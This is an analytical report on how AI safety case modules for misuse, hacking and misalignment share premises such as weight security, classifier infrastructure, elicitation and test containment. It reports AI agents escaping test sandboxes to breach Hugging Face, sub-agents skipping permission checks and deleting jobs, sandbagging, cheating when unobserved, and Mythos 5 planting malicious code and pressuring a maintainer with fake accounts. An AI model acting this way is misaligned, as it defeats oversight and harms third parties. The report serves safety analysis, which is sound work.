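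The objection is weaker for module C, because a skilled hacker can still gain from a model. In a September report on attackers who used its models, Anthropic (2026) argues that AI is less dangerous for enabling new exploits than for letting attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources.

A thief would also need expensive specialised hardware to run the model, since Anthropic describes its weights as several terabytes. That rules out most hobbyists, but anyone who could afford the break-in can probably afford to rent the machines. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Britain's AI Security Institute had the model attack a simulated company network, the median successful run cost $168 in model usage. A thief would pay more per attack, having no other customers to share the hardware with. High costs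 would limit a campaign against thousands of targets much more than they would limit one group asking laboratory questions for several weeks.

A third objection is that a thief gains little if an equally good model is free to download. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes the open-weight model GLM 5.3 as being as capable as Mythos 5, though it marks this as opinion and cites no tests. If that is right, stealing Mythos 5 would add little harm. The objection is weakest for newly trained models, since free models have had the least time to catch up with them.

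The objection also depends on which risk the module measures. Anthropic estimates both the risk its models add to what other developers' models already pose, and the total risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Free alternatives reduce the added risk but don't change the total. eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities benefit the public but sees major risks in those with such capabilities.

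A module can avoid the theft argument by showing that the model can't do the harm. In its February report, Anthropic relied on classifiers, vetting of exempted users and controls against theft to address known chemical and biological weapons. For novel weapons, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help enough, and the only safeguard it listed was continued testing of the model's capabilities. If Opus 4.6 had been stolen, the first argument would have failed but the second would still have held.

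An argument from inability has to cover everything a thief might do with the model, though, including training it on specialist data and giving it tools that don't exist yet. The developer can repeat its tests when such tools appear, but it can't recall the stolen copy. Such a module depends less on weight security and more on elicitation. It also fails once the model becomes capable enough to cause the harm in question. OpenAI now gives GPT-6.2 Astra its highest cyber rating, "Critical", so a module C for such a model would have to rest on safeguards.

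### What module M needs

A copy of the model on a criminal's computer can't sabotage the developer's research, so much of module M still holds after an ordinary theft. The more direct threat to the module is self-exfiltration, in which the model copies its own weights to machines outside the company. This is one of eight routes to harm in Anthropic's February report. Another is the model running unauthorised copies of itself on the company's own machines. The other six, such as poisoning the training data of future models or planting flaws in code, don't require the model to copy itself.

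A security control can help against one of these two routes and not the other. Limits on how fast data can leave the network slow down any thief, human or AI, because the weight files are so large. These limits don't help against a rogue copy that stays inside the network, where requiring a second employee to approve access to the weights matters more. Anthropic's security monitoring was built to catch outside hackers and malicious staff, and the company says only that it "may limit misaligned model actions".

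Anthropic does not claim to protect its weights from "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights, or the right to request temporary access. Despite the word "sophisticated", the definition depends on a person's permissions rather than their skill. Anthropic was using Opus 4.6 in research, model training and security work. An AI agent with permissions similar to an insider's would resemble the people this weight security is not meant to stop, so module M would have to rely on monitoring and on sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can reach.

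In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argues that irreversible harm from misaligned models used inside the company is likely to be mitigated. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that the company could reliably stop future models from escaping by copying themselves. He also sees no reason to expect that an escape by Model 2, a stronger model Anthropic keeps for internal use, would do little damage. He objects to Anthropic's reasoning and doesn't report any attempted escape.

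The February report also shows how easily the link between two modules can get lost. The chapter on chemical and biological weapons lists weight security among its safeguards. In the appendix on monitoring for sabotage, Anthropic says it relies on weight security too, but refers readers to "Appendix 7.12" for details. The public report's appendices end at 7.9, and weight security is in 7.8.

Of the three modules, C depends most on weight security, because the likely thieves are hackers, who could use a stolen model immediately and without a laboratory. B also depends on it heavily if it argues from safeguards, but the harm also requires the stolen copy to reach someone who needs its help. M depends on it for two of the eight routes.

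Suppose, for illustration, that a theft would defeat module C with 90% probability, B with 50% and M with 30%. If the chance of theft is still 4% and each module still fails 5% of the time overall, all three fail together with a probability of about 0.6%. That is far below the 4% in the original example but nearly fifty times the figure for independent modules.

### Which thieves developers claim to stop

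In 2024 the research organisation RAND published a scale of five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker a developer could probably keep from stealing its weights. Anthropic describes its own protection in terms of attackers, so the two can be compared roughly:

| RAND level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Anthropic's stated scope in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | In scope |
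| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | In scope |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Most criminal groups in scope, insiders with access to the weights out of scope |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking organisations | Out of scope |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Out of scope |

Anthropic also excludes about ten non-state groups that have the resources of a state and can build new attacks from zero-days (software flaws unknown to the software's makers). According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the August report keeps broadly the same scope and adds that no leading AI developer can currently stop the attackers it excludes.

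Until May 2025, the scope was wider, and the only insiders Anthropic excluded from it were "highly sophisticated" ones whom a state had compromised. That month Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. It also announced the protections now in force, more than 100 controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

A statement of scope describes an aim, and a module needs evidence that the developer achieves it. In its roadmap, updated in May 2026, Anthropic says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". It has set a deadline of July 2027 for completing most of a long list of security improvements, and doubts that isolated networks will be feasible in the next year or two.

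The August report describes ten controls but redacts caveats on six, without saying which six. The redactions are reasonable because publishing the weaknesses would help thieves, but they leave an outside reader of module B unable to tell which controls to trust.

Weight security also depends on the companies that host the weights. Anthropic offered Opus 4.6 through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its computing providers, and that Anthropic is therefore probably breaking a promise to withstand corporate espionage, since the promise would cover spies at the providers themselves. Whether Anthropic is breaking the promise depends on how one reads it, but the limit on security applies to any developer that rents its computers. In the running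 example, a flaw at one cloud company could defeat all three modules even if the developer's own security worked perfectly.

Other developers make similar commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that every policy it compared committed the developer to protecting more dangerous models from more sophisticated thieves. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used RAND's scale, recommending roughly level 2 for models that could substantially help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and level 3 or 4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 instead set a single "High" security standard for dangerous capabilities in biology, hacking and AI self-improvement. A single standard makes the shared premise easier to see, while separate levels let the developer match protection to the harm. If a model crosses several thresholds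 with separate levels, its weights need the highest level that any of them requires.

### How better hacking weakens the premise

Anthropic leaves attackers who can build new attacks from unknown flaws out of scope, and assumes there are few of them. A model that can do the same work could increase their number. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working exploits for them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. A criminal group with free use of such a model would start to resemble the attackers that Anthropic says it can't stop.

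The most recent evidence comes from the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is the hardest simulated company network the institute has built, and its designers left no deliberate way in. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model had first completed an earlier simulation, of a small and weakly defended network, only in April.

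The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. A thief who broke into an AI company would face staff who can respond to an alarm, and would still have to move terabytes of data out unnoticed. The result is strong evidence that the models can attack a hardened network without help, but only indirect evidence about weight theft.

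The security company Irregular tested models on real software and hardware, with more mixed results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the hardest category, "Elite". Anthropic had not claimed that it could keep out the most capable states. The results suggest that the models may not yet match such attackers, but they could still make weaker thieves considerably more dangerous.

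Someone who wanted a model's help to steal the weights would first have to get past the safeguards in module C or find a capable model without any. The classifiers therefore help protect the weights, and weight security helps prevent attackers from running the model without classifiers. If one fails, the other can fail too. For example, an attacker could bypass the classifiers, use the developer's own model to break into the company, and steal a copy that has no classifiers.

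When developers strengthen their safeguards by checking customers more closely and making it harder to copy a model's abilities from its answers, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. Anthropic makes this point in its August report, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. A developer that improves its classifiers may therefore also need better weight security.

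Defenders can use the same capabilities, and the developer has each new model before anyone else. Anthropic held Mythos 5 back from general release while it worked with other organisations to secure critical software. Yet the company expects attackers' capabilities to grow faster than its defences, so a developer can't assume that gains in defence will offset gains in attack.

If a new model raised the chance of theft in the illustration from 4% to 8%, module C's chance of failure would rise from 5% to 8.5%, B's to 6.9% and M's to 6.2%. The chance of all three failing together would double to 1.2%. A developer that reported the hacking result only in module C would miss the increases in B and M.

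## Misuse classifiers and the infrastructure behind them

A developer can lose the protection of its misuse classifiers even if its weights stay secure. A classifier stops a harmful request only if the developer's servers pass the request to it and act on the result. The same software and staff may handle these steps for several kinds of harm, so modules B and C can fail together even if each has an excellent classifier of its own.

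### From request to account action

Suppose the developer in the example has trained one classifier to recognise requests about biological weapons and another to recognise requests about hacking. Every customer's request goes through the same steps:

| Step | What happens | What modules B and C share |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The servers check the account or key behind the request | Account system, customer vetting |
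| Exemption | The serving code, which passes requests to the model, checks whether this customer may skip screening | Exemption list, serving code |
| Screening | Each classifier scores the request and the answer | Possibly the base model |
| Blocking | The serving code withholds an answer if the score is too high | Serving code |
| Logging | The system stores the flag and the conversation | Log storage |
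| Review | Automated monitors and staff look for misuse in the logs | Monitors, reviewers |
| Account action | The developer bans the customer or repairs the classifier | Account system, repair staff |

Only the screening step uses a different tool for each topic, and even there the modules may overlap. If the developer fine-tuned both classifiers from the same base model, text that the base model misreads could get past both.

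Anthropic's February report lists classifiers, offline monitoring, threat intelligence and rapid response as protections against known chemical and biological weapons. If the other layers start from the classifiers' flags, they are not fully independent of the classifiers, because a classifier that never ran leaves no flags to review.

Some users are exempted from classifiers because legitimate work, such as vaccine research, needs answers that a classifier would block. Anthropic vets these users and has also considered whether someone could hijack an exempted AI agent with internet access and use it for weapons work. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company thinks hijacking is extremely unlikely to give meaningful help with such work. One reason is that people who could hijack these agents would already be doing it to get free computing, and nobody knows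 of a large operation of that kind. This is a good argument against mass hijacking, but it is weaker against a single attacker who needs one agent for a few weeks.

The logs matter to both misuse modules. Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, because a hacking campaign or a weapons project can consist of requests that each look harmless. According to the same commentary, Anthropic has caught several attacks made through customers' stolen accounts or keys only by comparing many requests over time. The two modules may also share reviewers. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic uses one kind of label, "Generative Threat Groups", for everyone it has observed abusing AI, which suggests that specialists in different harms at least work from common records.

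### Errors of judgement and gaps in coverage

People can circumvent classifiers, so no module should treat one as a complete barrier. Classifiers can also block harmless requests. Fable 5's biology classifier blocked many harmless questions when the model was released, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes the repair. The company revised the written rules on what the classifier should allow, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research (work with both peaceful and dangerous uses). Such an error is confined to one topic, and the repair did not require changing the hacking classifier.

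A different kind of fault is a gap in coverage, where some traffic never reaches the classifier. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests it screens, but 2% of traffic bypasses it. If harmful requests are spread evenly across traffic, the developer still catches 97% of them. But it catches none from an attacker who finds the unscreened route and sends everything through it. Training the classifier better would not fix this, and if the bypass is in the serving code, it can affect every topic at once.

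### Eleven months of unscreened traffic

The best-documented gap of this kind was on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, where contractors recruited through outside vendors talk to its models and rate the answers for use in training. From May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with blocking biological classifiers, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from these platforms.

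About 50,000 people had access through those platforms, and they produced roughly 133 million exchanges. The Next Web reports that the vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating a fixed set of answers. The vendors vetted them, and many vendors could not have kept out even the individuals and small groups in Anthropic's threat model for known weapons. Anthropic thinks such a person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors before April 2026, for instance as a red-teamer.

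This happened because a setting meant for internal use was applied to the contractors' traffic. The setting switched off both blocking and the logging of the classifiers' flags, so no suspicious exchange reached a reviewer.

Prevention and detection therefore failed together. Suppose a wrong setting has a 2% chance each year of disabling blocking on some route, and a second wrong setting has a 2% chance of disabling logging there. If the two are independent, the chance of losing both blocking and logging in the same year is 0.04%, or one in 2,500. If one setting controls both, the chance is 2%, fifty times as high.

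The loss of logging also helps explain why the gap lasted so long. The contractors produced about 2.8 million exchanges a week, assuming an even rate. If working logs had exposed the gap after a week, it would have affected about a fiftieth as much traffic.

Some of these contractors were deliberately asking for harmful biological content in red-teaming exercises, and they could have noticed that nothing blocked their requests. But to test the model's own refusals, a red team needs the classifiers turned off, so the missing blocks may have looked normal.

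### What the later review could find

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' side of the conversations for harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

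The sample of 30 is the weakest part, because Anthropic thinks a red-teaming job is the route an attacker could have taken. If one of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had come from a real attacker, a random sample of 30 would have had an 8% chance of including it. With ten such transcripts, the chance of including at least one would have been about 57%. Even if the sample had included one, its reader might not have recognised it, because an attacker in that job would ask much the same questions as an honest colleague.

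Anthropic also notes that most of the conversations were short, and it believes meaningful help with a biological weapon takes repeated interaction over weeks. Mowshowitz disagrees, because an attacker might lack only one piece of knowledge and could get it in a single conversation. Even on Anthropic's view, the length of the conversations is weak evidence, because the average contractor had about 2,660 exchanges over the eleven months, enough to spread a long project over many short conversations. Anthropic itself argues for keeping data for 30 days because dangerous projects can look harmless one request at a time. The review would be more convincing if Anthropic had also grouped the transcripts by contractor, but the published results count only transcripts.

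The review by Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model, was only partly independent of the original classifiers. Sonnet 5 worked from the transcripts, so the setting that had disabled the classifiers could not affect it. However, Anthropic also trained Sonnet 5, told it what to look for and judged the results. Both the classifiers and the review could have missed a dangerous line of questioning that Anthropic's specialists had not thought of, and models from one developer may also make similar mistakes.

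Anthropic could measure part of this problem with the red-teaming transcripts. Many of them contain deliberate requests for harmful content, so the share that Sonnet 5 flagged would give a rough estimate of how much it misses. It is also unclear how much Sonnet 5 searched. The Next Web says the search covered every human turn in the period, while the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* refers to retained transcripts. The two descriptions match only if Anthropic had kept every transcript.

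An outside review would help with the rest. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with oversight powers over the company, to request external review of the risk reports. According to The Next Web, the trust had not requested one for the August report. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on what Anthropic had written and did not review the biological chapters. For now, Anthropic's review is good evidence against widespread or careless misuse but weak evidence against misuse by one careful person.

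### The revised rating and the search for other gaps

In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". The August report says the earlier one had not considered the human-feedback platforms as a source of risk, and changes the February rating to "low". This correction is separate from the higher misalignment rating, which Axios attributed to cybersecurity incidents.

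The gap probably did no harm, but its discovery also changed what Anthropic believed about the rest of its systems, which helps explain why the rating was raised. The August report, quoted by The Next Web, says there is now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Mowshowitz considers this the right thing to worry about. If someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, he would think it quite likely that they had found traffic the classifiers never screened.

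Finding one serious gap in a developer's settings can greatly raise the estimated chance of another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the developer is 90% sure it manages its settings well. If it does, a serious gap has a 2% chance of appearing in a year, and if it doesn't, the chance is 30%, so the overall chance is 4.8%. Finding one gap raises the probability of bad management from 10% to 62.5%, and the chance of a further gap to 19.5%. This fourfold increase would apply to every module whose safeguards depend on the same management.

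Two other incidents in the August report support the concern. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic had misconfigured the filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of training data, and did not notice for several generations of models. In the other, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of old instructions, the agent started further agents that skipped permission checks and that nobody monitored. One of them deleted many jobs, and people found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

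Of the three modules in the running example, a gap like the one in the contractors' traffic would directly undermine B. Its effect on C depends on whether the flag also disabled screening for hacking. The published accounts describe only biological classifiers, so whether it did at Anthropic is unknown. The August report has no chapter on hacking, so it has no module C where Anthropic would have had to address the question.

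The flag had no obvious direct effect on module M, but the incident with the deleted jobs shows a similar weakness there, since agents escaped both the restrictions and the record. The earlier table of premises shows module M as not using misuse classifiers, which is slightly too simple for Anthropic. Its August report includes blocking classifiers for internal use among the defences against misaligned models. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic expects a model to be able to get around these classifiers when it matters, so the argument probably depends little on them.

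### A vendor's access key

The contractors who obtained a key to Mythos Preview and other Anthropic models in April 2026 bypassed a different step, access control. They exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and used the key on models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks but did not give access to customer data or the company's core networks.

Anthropic's quick response began only when an outsider tipped it off. Its own monitoring had not caught the contractors in the preceding weeks.

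The access controls and the classifiers also failed in the same place. The Next Web reports that Mythos Preview ran there without blocking classifiers for biology, so no such classifier could stop anyone who got past the access controls. If modules B and C both rely on the claim that only approved customers can use the strongest model, a stolen key undermines both, even if the classifiers work. In this incident, module B also lost the protection of the classifiers.

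Anthropic checked the logs and considers the risk from the incident low. Mowshowitz agrees that the contractors were unlikely to have been working on biological weapons. He worries more about distillation, the use of a strong model's answers to train another model. The new model could have some of the same dangerous abilities without any of Anthropic's classifiers, and cancelling the key would not solve that problem.

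### Two products from one set of weights

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, so a test of the underlying model's capabilities applies to both, and the decision to offer only Fable 5 to the public rests largely on its classifiers. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company found a meaningful leap in offensive hacking ability and waited for Fable 5's safeguards to be ready before release.

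Besides its broader classifiers, Fable 5 had defences against distillation that Mythos 5 lacked when the report's coverage ended in July. Mythos 5 depends more on choosing customers carefully. A safety case module for Fable 5 can't rely on customer selection, because anyone can sign up. If a wrong setting gave Fable 5's customers Mythos 5's narrower screening, the public would have access to a product that Anthropic had decided to restrict.

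In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access and without Mythos 5's normal safeguards. In ten runs, the models acted against real targets on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 separate actions, including an attempt to plant hidden malicious code in an open-source project. The test does not show whether Fable 5's classifiers would have stopped any of these actions, so it is better evidence of the need for a safeguard than of how well these classifiers work.

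The boundary between the two products can also change after release. When Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier to allow more harmless questions, it changed a premise of the decision to release the model, so it checked the new classifier. A safety case that refers only to "the biology classifier" could stay the same through repeated revisions, even though its evidence might come from the first version.

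### The case for sharing one system

A developer has good reason to run all the classifiers through one system. It can concentrate its testers and engineers on that system, and a repair to the logging code protects against every kind of misuse. Two separate systems would mean two exemption lists and two sets of code to keep correct, perhaps with half the staff for each.

Suppose each of two separate systems has a 2% chance of a serious coverage gap in a year. If they are independent, the chance that at least one has a gap is almost 4%, and the chance that both do is 0.04%. Now suppose that combining them improves the developer's work enough to halve the chance of a gap to 1%. Gaps become about a quarter as common, but each one now affects both kinds of screening, so the chance of losing both is 25 times as high. The choice depends on whether the developer cares more about having fewer incidents,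 which favors the shared system, or about avoiding several harms at once, which favors separate ones.

The advantage also depends on testing the whole system. Anthropic's February report says the company assessed its classifiers through bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding weaknesses, and other red-teaming. The contractors' traffic was bypassing the classifiers at the time. Bounty hunters who attack a product from outside can't see a setting on a vendor's platform, so even a large programme would probably have missed the bypass. A simple check would have been to take a request that the classifiers should block, send it through every route to the model, and confirm that the system blocked it and recorded the flag.

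## Elicitation methods and test environments as shared evidence

In every domain, when testers try hard to get a model to do something dangerous and it stays below the level of concern, developers infer that it can't do the dangerous thing in use either. That follows only if the tests drew out the model's best performance. A developer that uses one testing method for modules B, C and M can therefore be wrong about all three for the same reason.

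### From a low score to a claim of inability

When Goemans and colleagues wrote their hacking template in 2024, developers mostly argued from inability rather than from safeguards. The argument has four steps:

1. State the objective, that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. Choose risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, the model lets a technical non-expert attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice.
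3. Turn each risk model into tasks for a test, such as capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice system.
4. Measure the model's performance and explain why a low score is enough evidence of inability.

Goemans and colleagues save effort in step two by choosing the easiest risk models, because an AI model that can't help with a basic attack probably can't help with a harder one. The elicitation premise appears in step four, where the developer must also show that the testers followed best practice. Steps two and three would differ considerably in a module on biological weapons, but step four could stay almost word for word the same, so the two modules could share a premise without either group of authors noticing.

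The premise that testers brought out a model's abilities matters only when the model fails a test. When two OpenAI models broke into the hardest practice network of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), they proved they could do it, regardless of how good the prompts were. A failed attempt could mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not bring it out.

Even a badly flawed elicitation method may not defeat every module, because the modules with the thinnest margins fail first. Suppose the level of concern is a score of 60 in each module, and the model scores 50 in C, 40 in B and 30 in M. If better prompts would have raised every score by a quarter, only C would reach the level of concern, at 62.5. If they would have doubled every score, all three would reach it.

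### Which way the errors point

| Fault in the tests | Modules B and C | Module M |
|---|---|---|
| Weak prompts or tools | Ability looks too low | Ability looks too low |
| Too little computing effort | Ability looks too low, especially in C | Ability looks too low, and the model has fewer chances to misbehave |
| Deliberate underperformance | Ability looks too low wherever the model holds back | Ability to deceive looks too low |
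| Suspicion of a test | Ability may look too low, too high or unchanged | Conduct usually looks too good, but can look too bad |
| Saturated tests | Scores set no upper limit on ability | Scores set no upper limit on ability |

Most of these errors make the model look safer than it is, so a developer can't expect them to cancel out across modules.

Computing effort is the easiest of the five to measure, because testers can give the same model a larger budget and see how its performance changes. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), AISI let the model use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still improving at that limit, so the result is a lower bound on the model's capability.

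An evaluation can also miss an ability if it makes too few attempts. The Decoder reports that a newer version of Mythos completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 30%, a single attempt would have had a 70% chance of failing. With a success rate of 1%, all ten attempts would fail 90% of the time, while an attacker who tried 300 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

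This matters more in some modules than in others. A hacker can often repeat an attack easily and see at once whether it worked, while someone following bad laboratory advice may lose weeks on each mistake. In module M, a clumsy attempt at sabotage could alert the monitors, so the model's reliability on the first try matters more than its best result in hundreds. A budget that is generous for B could therefore be far too small for C, even if the developer describes the testing in both modules as "strong elicitation".

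Few public retests improve only the method and leave the model unchanged. The earlier Mythos version had never completed Cooling Tower, but the model had also changed, so nobody can attribute the improvement to better testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a related problem with conduct. After limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, the company found new kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed, paused access and built new tests. A model that works for longer has more opportunities to do something unwanted, so short tests can make it look safer than it is in both module M and module C.

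Some faults exaggerate the danger. AISI's practice networks, for example, had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. This affects only module C, and it may not cancel out the effect of a budget that was too small.

### Underperformance and saturation

A model is sandbagging when it deliberately scores below its ability. Depending on its motive, it might do this in one subject or in all of them. There is still no settled method for detecting sandbagging, and in December 2025 AISI published the results of a comparison of ten methods.

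Sandbagging also makes the reasoning across modules circular. Modules B and C depend on M's conclusion that the model is not deceiving its testers. That conclusion rests partly on tests of covert capabilities, such as keeping secrets and reasoning without leaving a readable trace, and a deceptive model could fail those tests on purpose.

Anthropic's April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* on Mythos Preview has a similar dependency within a single module. The company assessed separately whether the model would attempt harm and whether monitoring and security would stop it, but listed covert-capability tests as evidence for both. If each assessment has a 10% chance of being wrong, including a 5% chance that an error in those tests defeats both, and their other errors are independent, the two fail together with a probability of 5.3%, compared with 1% if they were fully independent. Anthropic discloses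 this overlap, and its August report lists as a limitation that covert capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

A test is saturated when models score so highly that it no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones. According to Webull, Anthropic's most concrete tests of automated research have begun to saturate, and Anthropic kept its "low" rating for that risk with less confidence than before. AISI expected its undefended test networks to saturate too.

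Saturation is at least easy to notice, since nobody would mistake a near-perfect score for inability. Finding replacement evidence is harder, and developers have turned to softer evidence such as surveys of their own staff. One strong new model can also saturate tests in several domains, so several modules may need replacement evidence in the same month.

### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is now common enough to affect how every test of conduct should be read. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of how it behaves, in 96% of cases. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), draws on AISI's pre-release testing and concludes that many of the properties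 that make AI agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

The 96% figure measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, but not how sure it was or whether it then acted differently. Interpreting the figure also requires knowing how often the model has the same thought during ordinary work. If it also suspected a test in 96% of its real jobs, it could not use that suspicion to tell tests from real work.

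Anthropic has a stricter measure, in which an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites these figures and objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how far awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

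*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment using a honeypot, a task that tempts a model to cheat. When a line was added at the start saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a programming task that had exploitable flaws but was not designed as a trap. A developer who relied on obvious traps would therefore have overestimated the model's honesty.

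Defenders of modules B and C could reply that all this concerns conduct, and that a model can choose to behave well during a test but can't choose to have a skill it lacks, such as breaking into a computer. The measurements so far support them, since none of these figures shows a model showing less ability because it suspected a test. Suspicion could even improve a test of ability, if a model attacks targets more freely when it believes they are fake.

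The reply is weaker where ability and conduct overlap. In a hacking test, a route the designers did not intend may count as cheating, even though it would be a successful attack if a criminal used it. If Fable 5.2 avoids shortcuts when it suspects it is being tested, its hacking score could fall along with its cheating rate. The reply is weakest in module M, which tests for covert capabilities that a deceptive model would have good reason to hide. Suspicion of being tested threatens modules B and C mainly if the model also has a motive to score low.

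### Containment while the safeguards are off

To find the most a model can do, testers switch off the classifiers that protect the public version and rely on a sandbox to keep the model away from real systems. Containment is a second premise that modules can share, and it is both a safeguard and a condition of good evidence. If a model can leave the sandbox and look up the answers, its score no longer measures the ability being tested.

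In July 2026, OpenAI was running hacking tests on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable research model that it did not intend to release. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got onto the internet by exploiting a flaw, starting on 8 July, in an internal service that supplied software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, might hold solutions to their tasks. They broke into parts of its production systems between 11 and 13 July, using flaws in the platform and login details that other people had left exposed. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and contacted Hugging Face the next day.

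A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, made repairs, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, one day before the escape. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The agents had also used the same service to leave one another notes with login details and techniques, even though their runs should have been separate. Testers normally treat each run as an independent sample. Once agents can pass on what they learn, one success may lead to many others, and the overall score no longer measures what an agent can do alone.

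OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own transcripts, and it found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, the company noticed some that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a wider search of 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious. All four incidents occurred in tests from the same outside partner. In each test, the model had been told that it had no internet access, but a wrong setting had left the connection open.

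No model had to break out of anything in those four tests. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

A broken test can distort the evidence for two modules in opposite directions. AISI once accidentally set up a hacking test that was impossible to solve, and the model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to reach AISI's test infrastructure. A low score on that test would make the model look less capable in module C than it is, while the attempt to cheat would count against it in module M. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that a challenge is solvable before they run it.

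After the July incidents, testers stopped some of the work that safety cases depend on. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and could not resume most of its evaluation work until around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A containment failure can therefore leave a module short of new evidence even if nobody is harmed.

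The repairs improve containment, but they can also weaken elicitation in module C and increase evaluation awareness in module M. Anthropic's new rules for outside testers ban internet access by default, require the prompt to set out what is off limits, and require live monitoring that can end a run. Real attackers have internet access and set no such limits, so scores under these rules may understate what the model could do for them. A prompt that explains the boundaries of an exercise also reveals to the model that it is in one.

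### From a hacking test to a misalignment rating

AISI's July test of Mythos 5 began as a measurement for something like module C. The institute allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. It tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

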